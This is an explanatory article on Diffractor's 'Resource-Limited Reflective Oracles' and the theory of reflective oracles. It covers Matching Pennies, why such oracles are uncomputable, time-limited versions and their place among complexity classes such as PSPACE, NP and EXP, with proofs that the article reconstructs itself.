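# Diffractor's "Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles" and bounded self-reference

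## Why programs that predict each other need a special oracle

"Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles" is a short 2018 post by Diffractor on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. It is about reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. No computer can reproduce the original 2015 version. Diffractor looked for a version that a computer can work out, with the limitation that its answers need to be right only about programs that finish within a fixed number of steps.

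### Programs, steps and oracles

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time, following a finite table of rules, and its running time is the number of steps it takes before it halts. Some machines never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can determine, for every machine, whether it halts. Theorists add an oracle to study what would follow if a machine could get answers to such questions. The machine writes down a question and receives the answer at once, and theorists don't specify how the oracle finds it. A halting oracle answers whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts.

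Reflective oracles address a problem that arises even in very small games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano suppose that both players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that one can write such a pair of programs.) The obvious way for the first program to predict the second is to run its code. But that code runs the first program's code, which runs the second's again, without end, so neither simulation ever reaches a choice.

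A cleverer method than simulation would not help. Both programs are deterministic, so each always plays heads or always plays tails. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But then the first, predicting tails, plays tails as well, and the second should have played heads. No pair of fixed choices lets both programs predict correctly.

A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either. It lets each player predict any ordinary Turing machine, but the opponent has a halting oracle too, so it isn't an ordinary Turing machine. A stronger oracle that covers machines with halting oracles has the same problem, because it doesn't cover players that use the stronger oracle. No oracle can always give definite, correct answers about machines that have access to it. Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, describes a machine that would contradict any such oracle.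 It asks the oracle whether it will output heads or tails and then outputs the other, a trick logicians call diagonalisation.

Classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. If each player of Matching Pennies flips a fair coin, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. A choice of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone is called a Nash equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one if random strategies are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues object that the theory requires a game's description to list its players explicitly, as a special kind of object, whereas in the physical world a player is an object like any other, such as a rock or a cloud. They wanted agents that could treat an opponent as part of the environment, so they moved the randomness into the oracle.

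### The 2015 definition

The machines in question are probabilistic oracle machines: Turing machines that can also flip coins, with any rational odds, and put questions to an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), and it asks whether machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The definition covers machines that halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

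- if M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds. The definition is self-referential because M runs with O, so M may ask O about other machines that use O, or about M itself.

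Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when the question is the same. The applications depend on this independence. If the oracle always gave the same random answer to a repeated question, a Matching Pennies player could ask its opponent's question, learn the opponent's choice and win every round.

The liar machine shows how the definition avoids diagonalisation. Let M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), so that M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is greater than 0.5, the first condition requires x = 1, which makes 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x is less than 0.5, the second condition requires x = 0, which makes 1 − x equal to 1, another contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query 1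 with probability 0.5. The definition allows this because the oracle may randomise when M outputs 1 exactly half the time.

For one awkward machine, it is easy to work out by hand oracle answers that satisfy both conditions. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies them for all queries at once, using the kind of fixed-point theorem that also proves Nash equilibria exist.

### Choosing an action with one query

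Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Its model of the world is a program W, where W(a) returns what happens if the agent takes action a, and a utility function u scores each outcome between 0 and 1. The agent cannot simply run W(0) and W(1) many times and compare the averages, because the world may contain other agents doing the same, and the endless simulation would return. Instead, let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

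(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

and let the agent take whatever action O(E, 1/2) returns. If action 1 has the higher expected utility, E outputs 1 more than half the time and the oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle must answer 0. In a tie either action is fine, and the oracle may randomise.

In the paper's toy world, action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15. If utility is dollars divided by 20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so the agent takes action 0. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

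Each agent of this type consists of a single call to the oracle, so a world program can contain any number of them and still halt.

Suppose two such agents play Matching Pennies, with a win worth 1, a loss worth 0 and heads as action 1. The first player chooses heads with probability x and the second with probability y. Heads earns the first player y on average and tails earns 1 − y, so the first player's machine E outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − x. If y were above one half, the oracle would have to make the first player choose heads, so x would be 1. The second player's machine would then never output 1, which would force y to be 0. If y were below one half, the same reasoning would force y to be 1. So y must be one half. The oracle can randomize the second player's choice only if 1 − x is one half, so x must be one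 half too. Both players therefore choose heads with probability one half, although neither program contains a coin flip for choosing between heads and tails.

The general theorem covers any number of players with two actions each. Their choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the two conditions on the players' queries. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also arises from some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and the theory doesn't specify which it should be. Playing Nash equilibria also has a drawback, which is that these agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Fallenstein confirmed to a commenter on his 2014 post. He added that he wasn't recommending this.

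One can also turn queries into games. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players from any finite set of n queries whose machines each make at most B oracle calls, all on queries in the set. Each query (M, p) has a main player. Action 0 earns this player p, and action 1 earns, on average, the probability that M outputs 1. In equilibrium, the player's probability of choosing action 1 satisfies the two conditions, so it can serve as the oracle's probability of answering 1. The other 2nB players supply independent copies of that probability, since a machine may make the same query several times. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will therefore find an oracle for such a set.

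### Approachable, but not computable

The situation is worse for the full oracle, which has to handle infinitely many queries. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) settled how much worse in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using a slightly wider definition that also covers machines that may run forever. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5. For p in between, either answer is allowed, as if the remaining 0.2 probability were divided between the two outputs.

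No program can compute the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle. If one could, we could build a machine T that computes the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query (T, 1/2), to within 1/3, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. T is deterministic, so it outputs 1 either always or never, and the oracle's probability must be exactly 1 or exactly 0. An estimate within 1/3 is good enough to tell those apart, so T always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. T works like the liar machine, except that it uses the probability of the oracle's answer instead of a single random bit drawn with that probability.

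Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers, though with no way to know how close the current guess is. The program works with finite tables. A table at level k answers only the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k, and the program tests it by running the machines in those queries for k steps. If the table breaks one of the conditions, the program discards it; otherwise it tries to extend the table to level k + 1 with finer rounding. Each level has finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, some chain of extensions never fails, so the early entries eventually settle. But a table that has survived a million levels may still fail at the next one, and then the program has to backtrack.

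It follows that a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, which is surprising because it answers questions about what programs output. If some machine could use any reflective oracle to decide halting, it could also compute when the guesses for the limit-computable oracle had settled to within 1/3, and so could build T after all. The oracle can answer arbitrarily in some cases, which removes just enough information to prevent this.

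### Agents inside the world they reason about

Fallenstein and Taylor did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The idea is a little older than the paper. In a comment on Fallenstein's 2014 post, Paul Christiano recalled discussing a similar oracle with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and working it out with Taylor that April, after a workshop at the institute. Fallenstein had reached a closely related idea through set theory, and Christiano suggested that using Turing machines would make it easier for computer scientists to follow.

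The institute's interest came from a gap in the standard theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits, has guarantees when a computable process produces the bits. But the method is uncomputable, so the guarantees don't cover an environment that contains such a predictor. In *Forum Digest*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) presented reflective oracles as progress on this problem but not a complete solution.

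Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the wider set of difficulties. Traditional models place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. The paper's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, which sends actions to an environment and gets observations and rewards back. An embedded agent has to reason about itself as one more physical thing, using models that fit inside the world they describe. Reflective oracles handle self-reference well, since the agent, its rivals and its surroundings are all programs of one kind. But they do badly at keeping the agent's models small enough to fit inside its world, because an agent that relies on an uncomputable oracle in effect has unlimited processing power, which nothing physical has. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents decide with finite resources, and offer the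 perfect reasoner as a first approximation.

People were already thinking about limits before the 2015 paper. An early version of the oracle, which Fallenstein posted in the winter of 2014–15, gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 whatever oracle they use. One commenter asked whether that requirement was necessary, but added that dropping it would make the oracle harder to use in AIXI unless there were another restriction, such as an upper bound on the computational complexity of the world, perhaps exponentially larger than the agent's own. The commenter was very probably Christiano, because Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) drops the requirement and credits a "comment thread with Paul" for the new version.

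In the same discussion, Taylor thought the problem was computable for finitely many programs that always halt. The method is to list every call that any of the programs could make, write down the constraints that the two conditions place on each answer, and search for probabilities that satisfy them all. Halting with probability 1 is not enough, because a machine that picks a query at random from the infinite list of all queries and then asks it halts with probability 1, yet there is no finite list of the calls it might make. A machine with a fixed number of steps, however, can write down only finitely many different queries.

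## Setting a time limit that keeps the oracle computable

Diffractor's first attempt makes the limit depend on the input. Every machine receives a number n, and the oracle has to be right about machines that run in time polynomial in n, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. A query is the question of whether a machine T, given n, outputs a string of bits x with probability greater than some number p before its time runs out. If T makes no oracle calls, you can find the answer by drawing the tree of T's possible runs, with a branch at every coin flip, and adding up the probabilities of the branches that end in x. The tree is finite because every branch stops at the time limit.

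### How a chain of queries escapes the limit

Once machines can call the oracle, a limit of this kind no longer holds. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* gives a counterexample built from any program A that takes no input. The machine Em(A), given n, does the following:

1. It simulates A for n steps. If A halts, Em(A) outputs whatever A outputs.
2. If A hasn't halted, it asks the oracle whether Em(A), given 2^n, outputs x. If the answer is yes it outputs x, and otherwise it outputs something else.

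Em(A) stays within its time limit for every n, because simulating n steps takes roughly n log n steps and 2^n is quick to write (in binary, it is a 1 followed by n zeros). The oracle therefore has to be right about Em(A) every time. But each copy of Em(A) queries the oracle about a copy with exponentially more time. Starting from n = 5, the next values of n are 32, about 4.3 billion, and then a number with about 1.3 billion digits. If A halts, the chain eventually reaches a copy with enough time to simulate all of it.

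Suppose A outputs x. The copy in which A halts outputs x with certainty, so the oracle must answer yes about that copy. The copy before it then outputs x with certainty, and so on back to n = 5. If A outputs anything else, every answer must be no, by the same reasoning. So for every A that halts, a query about a machine with input 5 reveals what A outputs.

No computable oracle could do this, for the same reason that no program can compute the full reflective oracle. If a program could estimate the answers, one could build a machine D that estimates whether Em(D), given 5, outputs 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite. Because D halts, the oracle's answer must be correct and certain, but D's output always makes that answer wrong.

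If A never halts, the chain has no last copy, and the oracle could answer yes at every stage or no at every stage without contradiction. So, like the full reflective oracle, it isn't a halting oracle. Such an oracle exists, because a full reflective oracle can answer all these queries, but the polynomial limit doesn't make it computable.

### One limit for the whole chain

Diffractor fixes this by not letting a machine given n query the oracle about a number larger than n. One first picks an increasing function f, which may be linear, polynomial or exponential. Every machine in the chain must finish within f(n) steps and make queries no longer than f(n) symbols, where n is the number at the start of the chain. When Em(A) starts at 5 and queries the oracle about 32, it breaks the rule, and the oracle may return any answer.

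For a fixed n, f(n) is a number, C. An oracle is C-reflective if it correctly answers every query about a probabilistic oracle machine that uses the same oracle and halts with probability 1 within C steps. It may randomise when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p. It may give any answer about a machine that runs for longer than C steps.

In later posts, Diffractor calls this a bounded reflective oracle and weakens the requirement slightly. The oracle has to be right about a machine only if the machine halts in time and queries the oracle only about machines with the same time limit. Suppose M halts in ten steps but queries the oracle about a machine N that needs a million, and C is 10. Under the first definition, the oracle may answer at random about N, but it must then be right about what M does with that answer. Under the later definition, it may answer at random about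 both. Any oracle that meets the first definition also meets the second, so proving that the first can be met is enough.

### Why such an oracle exists and can be computed

Diffractor worked out the post's theorems in about two hours, and the argument for existence is one sentence long. Either a finite set of machines all call one another and an equilibrium exists, or some machine breaks the limit and the oracle can return anything. One reader commented that this didn't seem rigorous and should probably be fixed first, though they expected the proof to work. Another asked for clear formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

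The 2015 paper implies that C-reflective oracles exist. A reflective oracle is right about every machine that halts with probability 1, which includes every machine that halts within C steps, so every reflective oracle is also C-reflective for any C. But this doesn't provide a computable oracle. The general proof by Fallenstein and colleagues treats the answer probabilities for all queries as one point in an infinite-dimensional space, then applies a generalised version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that the proof is nonconstructive and uses the axiom of choice, so it offers no method for finding the answers.

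Their Theorem 5.1 does offer one. This is the result that turns n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, and it places three conditions on the set of queries:

- the set is finite;
- it is closed, meaning that machines in the set only ask queries in the set, whatever answers they get;
- it is bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than B calls.

The machines a C-reflective oracle has to be right about don't meet these conditions as they stand. There are infinitely many of them, because a program can contain any amount of code it never reaches. Whether a program halts in time can also depend on the oracle's answers, so one can't list these machines before knowing the oracle.

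Cutting every machine off at C steps solves both problems. Diffractor's post doesn't contain the following proof, which is a reconstruction worked out here.

1. List every query of at most C symbols. A machine with C steps can't write a longer one, so the list includes everything such a machine could ask.
2. Replace each machine M on the list with a machine M_C, which runs M for C steps and then stops. If M has halted with output 1, M_C outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. Whenever M asks about a machine N, M_C asks about N_C instead.
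3. The new set of queries is finite. It is closed because M_C can only ask about machines on the list, and it is bounded with B = C because every call takes at least one step.
4. Build the game from Theorem 5.1, find a Nash equilibrium and read the oracle's answer probabilities off the strategies of the main players. Use the answers about M_C as the answers about M.
5. If someone asks a query longer than C symbols, cut its machine off at C steps in the same way. That machine can only ask queries on the list, whose answer probabilities are now known, so a finite calculation gives its probability of outputting 1. The oracle answers 1 if this is greater than p and 0 if not.

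If M halts within C steps with probability 1, then M and M_C output 1 with the same probability, and the oracle's answers about M are correct. If M is slower, the oracle counts an unfinished run as an output of 0, which the definition allows. So the post's argument had a gap that could be filled, as the reader said.

Even for a slow machine, this oracle answers 1 for every p below a certain value and 0 for every p above it, and can randomise only at that value. The definition doesn't require this. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require the same behaviour of the unlimited oracle and call an oracle that meets this requirement a step reflective oracle. The broader definition that Leike and colleagues used doesn't require it.

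The earlier proof that no program can compute a reflective oracle doesn't apply here. We can still write the contrary machine T from that proof, but computing the oracle's answer takes T past C steps, so the oracle no longer has to be right about T. The same argument shows that computing the oracle must be slow. If a program could find every answer in much less than C steps, T would finish in time and the contradiction would return.

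### Independent answers and irrational odds

Most players in the game exist to supply independent answers to repeated queries. A main player chooses only one action per game, so two answers taken from that action would be identical. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give each main player B copy players, each paired with an auxiliary player.

A copy player earns 1 by choosing the same action as its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it plays 0 while the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or if it plays 1 while the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. If the main player plays 1 with probability q and the copy plays 1 with probability r, the auxiliary player earns r(1 − q) on average from playing 0 and (1 − r)q from playing 1. When q is strictly between 0 and 1, the auxiliary player can't always play the same action, because the copy would match it and it would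 do better to switch. It must therefore be indifferent between the two actions, so r(1 − q) = (1 − r)q, which gives r = q. The paper shows separately that r = q also holds when q is 0 or 1. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so each copy's action is an independent sample that equals 1 with probability q.

Repeated queries can also force the oracle to use irrational probabilities. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle twice on whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². If that probability were above one half, x would have to be 1, and M would never output 1. If it were below one half, x would have to be 0, and M would always output 1. So x² must be one half, and x is 1/√2.

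Searching through fractions would never find this oracle exactly, but standard algorithms can find a solution to any desired accuracy because the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. To answer 1 with probability 1/√2, a computer can generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 until one differs from the corresponding digit of 1/√2, then answer 1 if the random number is smaller. With probability 1, this takes a finite number of digits.

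The computation required is very large. With C = 10 and queries written in binary, there are up to 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 queries, counting the empty string. Each needs 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 players, for a total of up to 42,987. A full table of the game's outcomes would then need 2^42,987 entries, a number with nearly 13,000 digits. These figures overstate the size of the game, since most short strings don't describe a machine and a probability, and a machine that spends ten steps writing one query can't make nine more. But ten steps are too few for almost any useful program, and the bound on the number of players roughly doubles with each extra step, reaching about 86 million at C = 20.

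### Two cases small enough to solve by hand

Let M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), which is the liar machine with a different threshold, and suppose C is large enough for M to halt in time. M makes one query, about itself, so the game has three players. The main player earns 0.3 from action 0, and earns 1 from action 1 whenever its copy plays 0. If both choose 1 with probability x, action 1 earns 1 − x on average. If 1 − x were greater than 0.3, the main player would always choose 1, making 1 − x equal 0, and if it were less than 0.3, the main player would always choose 0, making 1 − x equal 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x = 0.3, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability x = 0.7.

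M outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle's odds at the threshold are not an estimate of M's output. To find M's probability of outputting 1, a machine can query the oracle at other values of p. The oracle always answers 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above it. Wyeth and colleagues use this in a binary search, in which each query halves the range where the probability can lie.

Now let M = O(M, 0.5), so that M repeats the oracle's answer instead of reversing it. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M also outputs 1 with probability x. There are three fixed points:

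| Oracle's probability of answering 1 | What M does | Why the oracle is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always outputs 0 | M's probability is below 0.5, so the answer must be 0 |
| 1/2 | outputs 1 half the time | M's probability is exactly 0.5, so any odds are allowed |
| 1 | always outputs 1 | M's probability is above 0.5, so the answer must be 1 |

No other value works, because an x between 0 and 1/2 would have to be 0, and an x between 1/2 and 1 would have to be 1. All three oracles are right about M, and M's source code gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

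### Many correct oracles, and why agents must share one

The same three fixed points appear when two agents want to coordinate. Suppose each chooses heads or tails and both earn 1 if they match. With the decision rule from the 2015 paper, each agent's machine E outputs 1 with the probability that the other agent chooses heads. The agents can then both choose heads, both choose tails, or each choose heads with probability 1/2.

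Suppose one agent uses an oracle under which both agents would choose heads, and the other uses an oracle under which both would choose tails. Each oracle is right about agents that use it, but here the two agents use different oracles. The first chooses heads and the second chooses tails, each expecting the other to make the same choice, so they never match even though both oracles satisfy the definition.

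This is why the theory gives every machine access to the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) still begins by fixing one reflective oracle, and all the hypotheses that the predictor considers depend on that choice. For the time-limited version, agents would also have to agree on C and on how to choose among the game's equilibria. Two computers running different equilibrium-finding algorithms could produce different correct oracles.

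The choice of oracle can matter even when no machine queries it about itself. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes a player A that flips a fair coin and a player B that queries the oracle on whether A outputs 1 more than half the time. The true probability is exactly one half, so the oracle can answer 1 with any probability r. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B repeats the query and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. B therefore makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 these are 25%, 25% and 50%, while at r = 1 B always makes move 1.

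An even mixture of those two strategies would choose move 1 with probability 62.5%, move 2 with 12.5% and move 3 with 25%. No oracle produces this mixture, because choosing move 1 that often requires r to be about 0.79, which gives move 2 a probability of about 16.6%. This matters for existence proofs because Kakutani's theorem requires that mixtures of allowed responses also be allowed. The oracle's answers meet this requirement, since every r from 0 to 1 is allowed at a threshold, but the resulting strategies may not. It is therefore safer to look for a fixed point among the answers.

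Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed choosing among fixed points by looking for a Pareto optimal oracle, meaning that no other oracle would make one player better off without making another worse off. For example, suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any probability from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point, and both players would prefer the one where they always cooperate.

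If this rule is applied to all machines at once, every oracle counts as optimal, because for every machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, and any change that helps one hurts the other. Garrabrant proposed considering only the players whose outputs a computation depends on. A third party who wants both prisoners to defect then has no effect on the choice, because neither prisoner's program refers to that party. Garrabrant later stopped working on the idea, and Diffractor continued it.

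## What the time-limited oracle can compute

Diffractor describes how much a machine gains from a time-limited oracle by defining a complexity class, a set of problems that machines can solve within a given resource limit. The problems are yes-or-no questions about an input of n symbols, and a problem is in the class if some machine with an f(n)-reflective oracle can answer it in at most f(n) steps. The same function limits both the machine and the oracle, so if the machine gets n² steps, the oracle is reliable only about machines that also finish within n² steps.

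The post doesn't specify what happens when several oracles are correct. The natural requirement is that the machine answer correctly, with certainty, whichever of them it uses. Below, "the oracle class" means the problems such a machine can solve when f is a polynomial.

### Time, memory and guessing

Complexity theorists mostly measure computation in steps (time) or memory cells (space). A machine can reuse memory but not time, so it can compute more with a given number of cells than with the same number of steps. With 300 bits of memory, a machine can go through 2^300 different memory contents, about 2 × 10^90, before repeating one.

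A nondeterministic machine can guess, meaning that at some steps it has two possible moves. It answers yes if at least one sequence of moves leads to a yes. No real computer works this way, but the idea is useful for studying problems whose solutions are easy to check and seem hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true.

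| Class | What the machine may use | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | finding whether a short enough route joins two towns |
| NP | polynomial time, with guessing | satisfiability |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory | who wins a board game with a polynomial limit on its length |
| EXP | exponential time | who wins chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the game's length |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | whether two search patterns match the same texts, if the patterns may use a "repeat twice" operator |

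Each class in the table contains all the ones above it. P is smaller than EXP, and PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE, because enough extra time or memory always lets machines solve new problems. But nobody has published a proof that any class is smaller than the one directly below it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about arithmetic circuits. Theorists have seen it as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P versus NP was still publicly unsolved on 28 November, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, discussed the security risks if AI solved it.

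### Passing a computation along a chain

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proves in Theorem 1 that if an ordinary machine can solve a problem with f(n) cells of memory, a machine with the oracle can solve it in f(n) steps, up to a constant factor. The oracle class therefore contains PSPACE. Diffractor compares the proof to a long line of people sharing a calculation on a sheet of paper, each doing a little work and handing the sheet on.

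A reader commented that they understood everything in the post except this proof. It needs a few more steps than the post gives.

Let A be the ordinary machine. Its state s at any moment consists of the contents of its memory, the position it is reading and the rule it is following. For each state s, let N_s be an oracle machine that does the following:

1. It advances A by one step from s.
2. If A has halted, N_s outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.
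3. If A hasn't halted, N_s calls the new state s′, asks the oracle whether N_s′ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the answer.

All these machines run the same program on different data, so a query about one of them is only a constant factor longer than f(n). (Diffractor has each machine advance A by k steps, but one step is enough, since each machine spends most of its time writing the query.) Each N_s finishes within c·f(n) steps, where c depends on A but not on the input. A c·f(n)-reflective oracle must therefore be right about all of them.

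Suppose A answers yes after a million steps. The last machine in the chain makes no query and outputs 1 with certainty, so the oracle must answer 1 about it. The machine before it outputs that answer, so it also outputs 1 with certainty, and the oracle must answer 1 about it too. The same argument applies to each earlier machine, back to the start of the chain, where a single query gives A's answer.

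The chain can contain exponentially many machines, but the machine that solves the problem runs only the first. The oracle's answer to its query is already fixed, because any other answer would violate the conditions somewhere along the chain. The proof may have seemed unclear because it appears to require running every machine.

This argument works only if there is a last machine. Suppose A rejects by cycling through a loop of states forever. Each machine in the loop then repeats the oracle's answer about the next one, so the loop has the same three fixed points as the machine M = O(M, 0.5), and we can't tell from any of them that A is looping.

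The remedy is to give A a counter that stops it once it must have repeated a state. With 300 cells of one bit each and 100 rules, A has 100 × 300 × 2^300 possible states, which is less than 2^315, so a 315-bit counter is long enough. The counter roughly doubles the memory. When it runs out, the machine outputs 0. This requires f(n) to be easy to compute, because f(n) determines the counter's length. Diffractor makes that assumption only for Theorem 2.

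### Replacing guesses with coin flips

By Theorem 2, a machine with the oracle can solve in about f(n) steps whatever a nondeterministic machine can solve in f(n) steps. The proof replaces every guess with a fair coin flip. If the nondeterministic machine makes at most m guesses, any sequence of guesses that leads to a yes comes up with probability at least 1/2^m. If there is no such sequence, the probability of a yes is 0. The machine can tell these cases apart with one oracle query, however small the difference.

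The threshold needs some care. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a) and (not b or c).

The second part makes a false, so the first makes b true, and the third then makes c true. Only this one of the eight possible assignments satisfies the formula, so a machine that picks an assignment at random and outputs 1 if the formula is true will output 1 with probability 1/8.

If we ask whether this probability is greater than 1/8, the oracle may answer at random, because the probability equals the threshold. A threshold of 0 fails when the formula has no solution, because the probability is then exactly 0. A threshold of 1/16 works for every formula with three variables, because the oracle must answer 1 if there is at least one solution and 0 if there are none. For n variables we can use 1/2^(n+1), which takes only about n binary digits to write. Diffractor's threshold is 2^(−c·f(n)), which works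 as long as c·f(n) is larger than the number of guesses.

The same machine can also count solutions. With three variables, the probability is always a multiple of 1/8, so the oracle never randomises at thresholds such as 3/16 or 5/16. There are nine possible counts, from 0 to 8, and a binary search finds the right one in at most four queries. For n variables, it takes at most n + 1 queries.

An ordinary computer checking random assignments would need about 10^30 attempts on average to solve a formula with 100 variables and one solution. Better algorithms exist, but theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm's running time grows exponentially on formulas whose parts each contain three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old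 Computer Science Assumption* (2026). If the hypothesis is false, then for any exponential rate, such as 1.001^n, some algorithm is faster, but it may still be far slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. That would reduce the oracle's known advantage on satisfiability without removing it.

When f is easy to compute, Theorem 1 already covers every problem that Theorem 2 does. An ordinary machine can try every sequence of guesses in turn and erase its work after each one, so it needs only about f(n) cells of memory. Theorem 2 adds a much shorter method, which makes one query about a machine that doesn't use the oracle.

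The two theorems don't prove that the oracle makes polynomial-time machines more powerful, because if P = PSPACE, such machines could solve all these problems without it.

### Looking up one cell at a time

The oracle can do more than either theorem shows. The following argument and the upper bound after it are from this report, not the post.

In the proof of Theorem 1, every query contains all of A's memory, so A can't use more memory than fits in a query. But a machine can make several queries and use them to look up individual cells.

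We can write a run of A as a grid. Row t shows the tape after t steps, with one column for each cell. Each entry records the symbol in its cell and, if A is reading that cell, which rule A is following. Since A moves at most one cell per step, an entry depends only on three entries in the row above: the one in the same column and its two neighbours.

Let each entry take b bits, with a separate oracle machine for each bit. In row 0, the machine reads its bit from the input. In every later row, it queries the oracle at threshold 1/2 for each of the 3b bits in the three entries above, then applies A's rules and outputs its own bit.

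The machines in row 0 make no queries and output the correct bits with certainty, so the oracle must answer queries about them correctly. The machines in row 1 therefore get correct answers and output the correct bits, and the same holds for each later row. Every query is about an earlier row, so there are no loops. If A writes its answer in a particular cell and leaves it there, a query about that cell in the last row returns A's answer.

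A run of 2^100 steps has more than 10^30 rows, but a machine can specify any row with about 100 bits, and any column with about as many. If an entry takes 6 bits, each machine makes 18 queries. Answering these queries by recursion would take far longer than running A, since each query leads to 18 more. The oracle avoids this because all the machines share one set of answers, and only one set is correct for the whole grid.

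In general, a machine with the oracle can solve in f(n) steps any problem that an ordinary machine can solve in 2^f(n) steps, again up to a constant factor. The function f(n) must be easy to compute, and it must be at least n because each query has to include the input. The oracle class therefore contains EXP. Since P is smaller than EXP, the oracle adds power whether or not P equals NP.

### An upper bound

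The reader who asked about Theorem 1 also wanted an upper bound on the power of the class, but there seems to be no published answer. Later work has mostly studied the unlimited oracle, for which Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class and nothing outside it. Diffractor says only that the time-limited oracle falls short of "true omniscience". This follows because the oracle is computable, so a computer can solve every problem in the class.

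Writing the oracle's conditions as algebra gives a better bound. Every machine is cut off at C = f(n) steps, as in the proof that the oracle exists.

For each query of at most C symbols, let an unknown x between 0 and 1 be the probability that the oracle answers 1. There are fewer than 2^(C+1) unknowns, and they describe the oracle's behaviour completely because separate calls are independent.

Next, take a machine M and follow every possible run. Each step has at most two outcomes, so there are at most 2^C runs. The probability of a run is a product of at most C factors, one for each coin flip or oracle answer. Adding up the runs that end in 1 gives a polynomial P_M in the unknowns. The oracle is right about the query (M, p) if

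(P_M ≤ p or x = 1) and (P_M ≥ p or x = 0).

The earlier machine that queries the oracle about itself twice has P_M = 1 − x², and at p = 1/2 the conditions again give x = 1/√2. Repeating the query squares x, so this method doesn't need the extra players from the game.

We can combine the conditions for all the queries, plus the condition that the machine solving our problem outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, into one long sentence stating that some real numbers satisfy them all. A correct oracle always exists, and the machine gives the same answer with every correct oracle, so the sentence is true exactly when the answer to the problem is yes.

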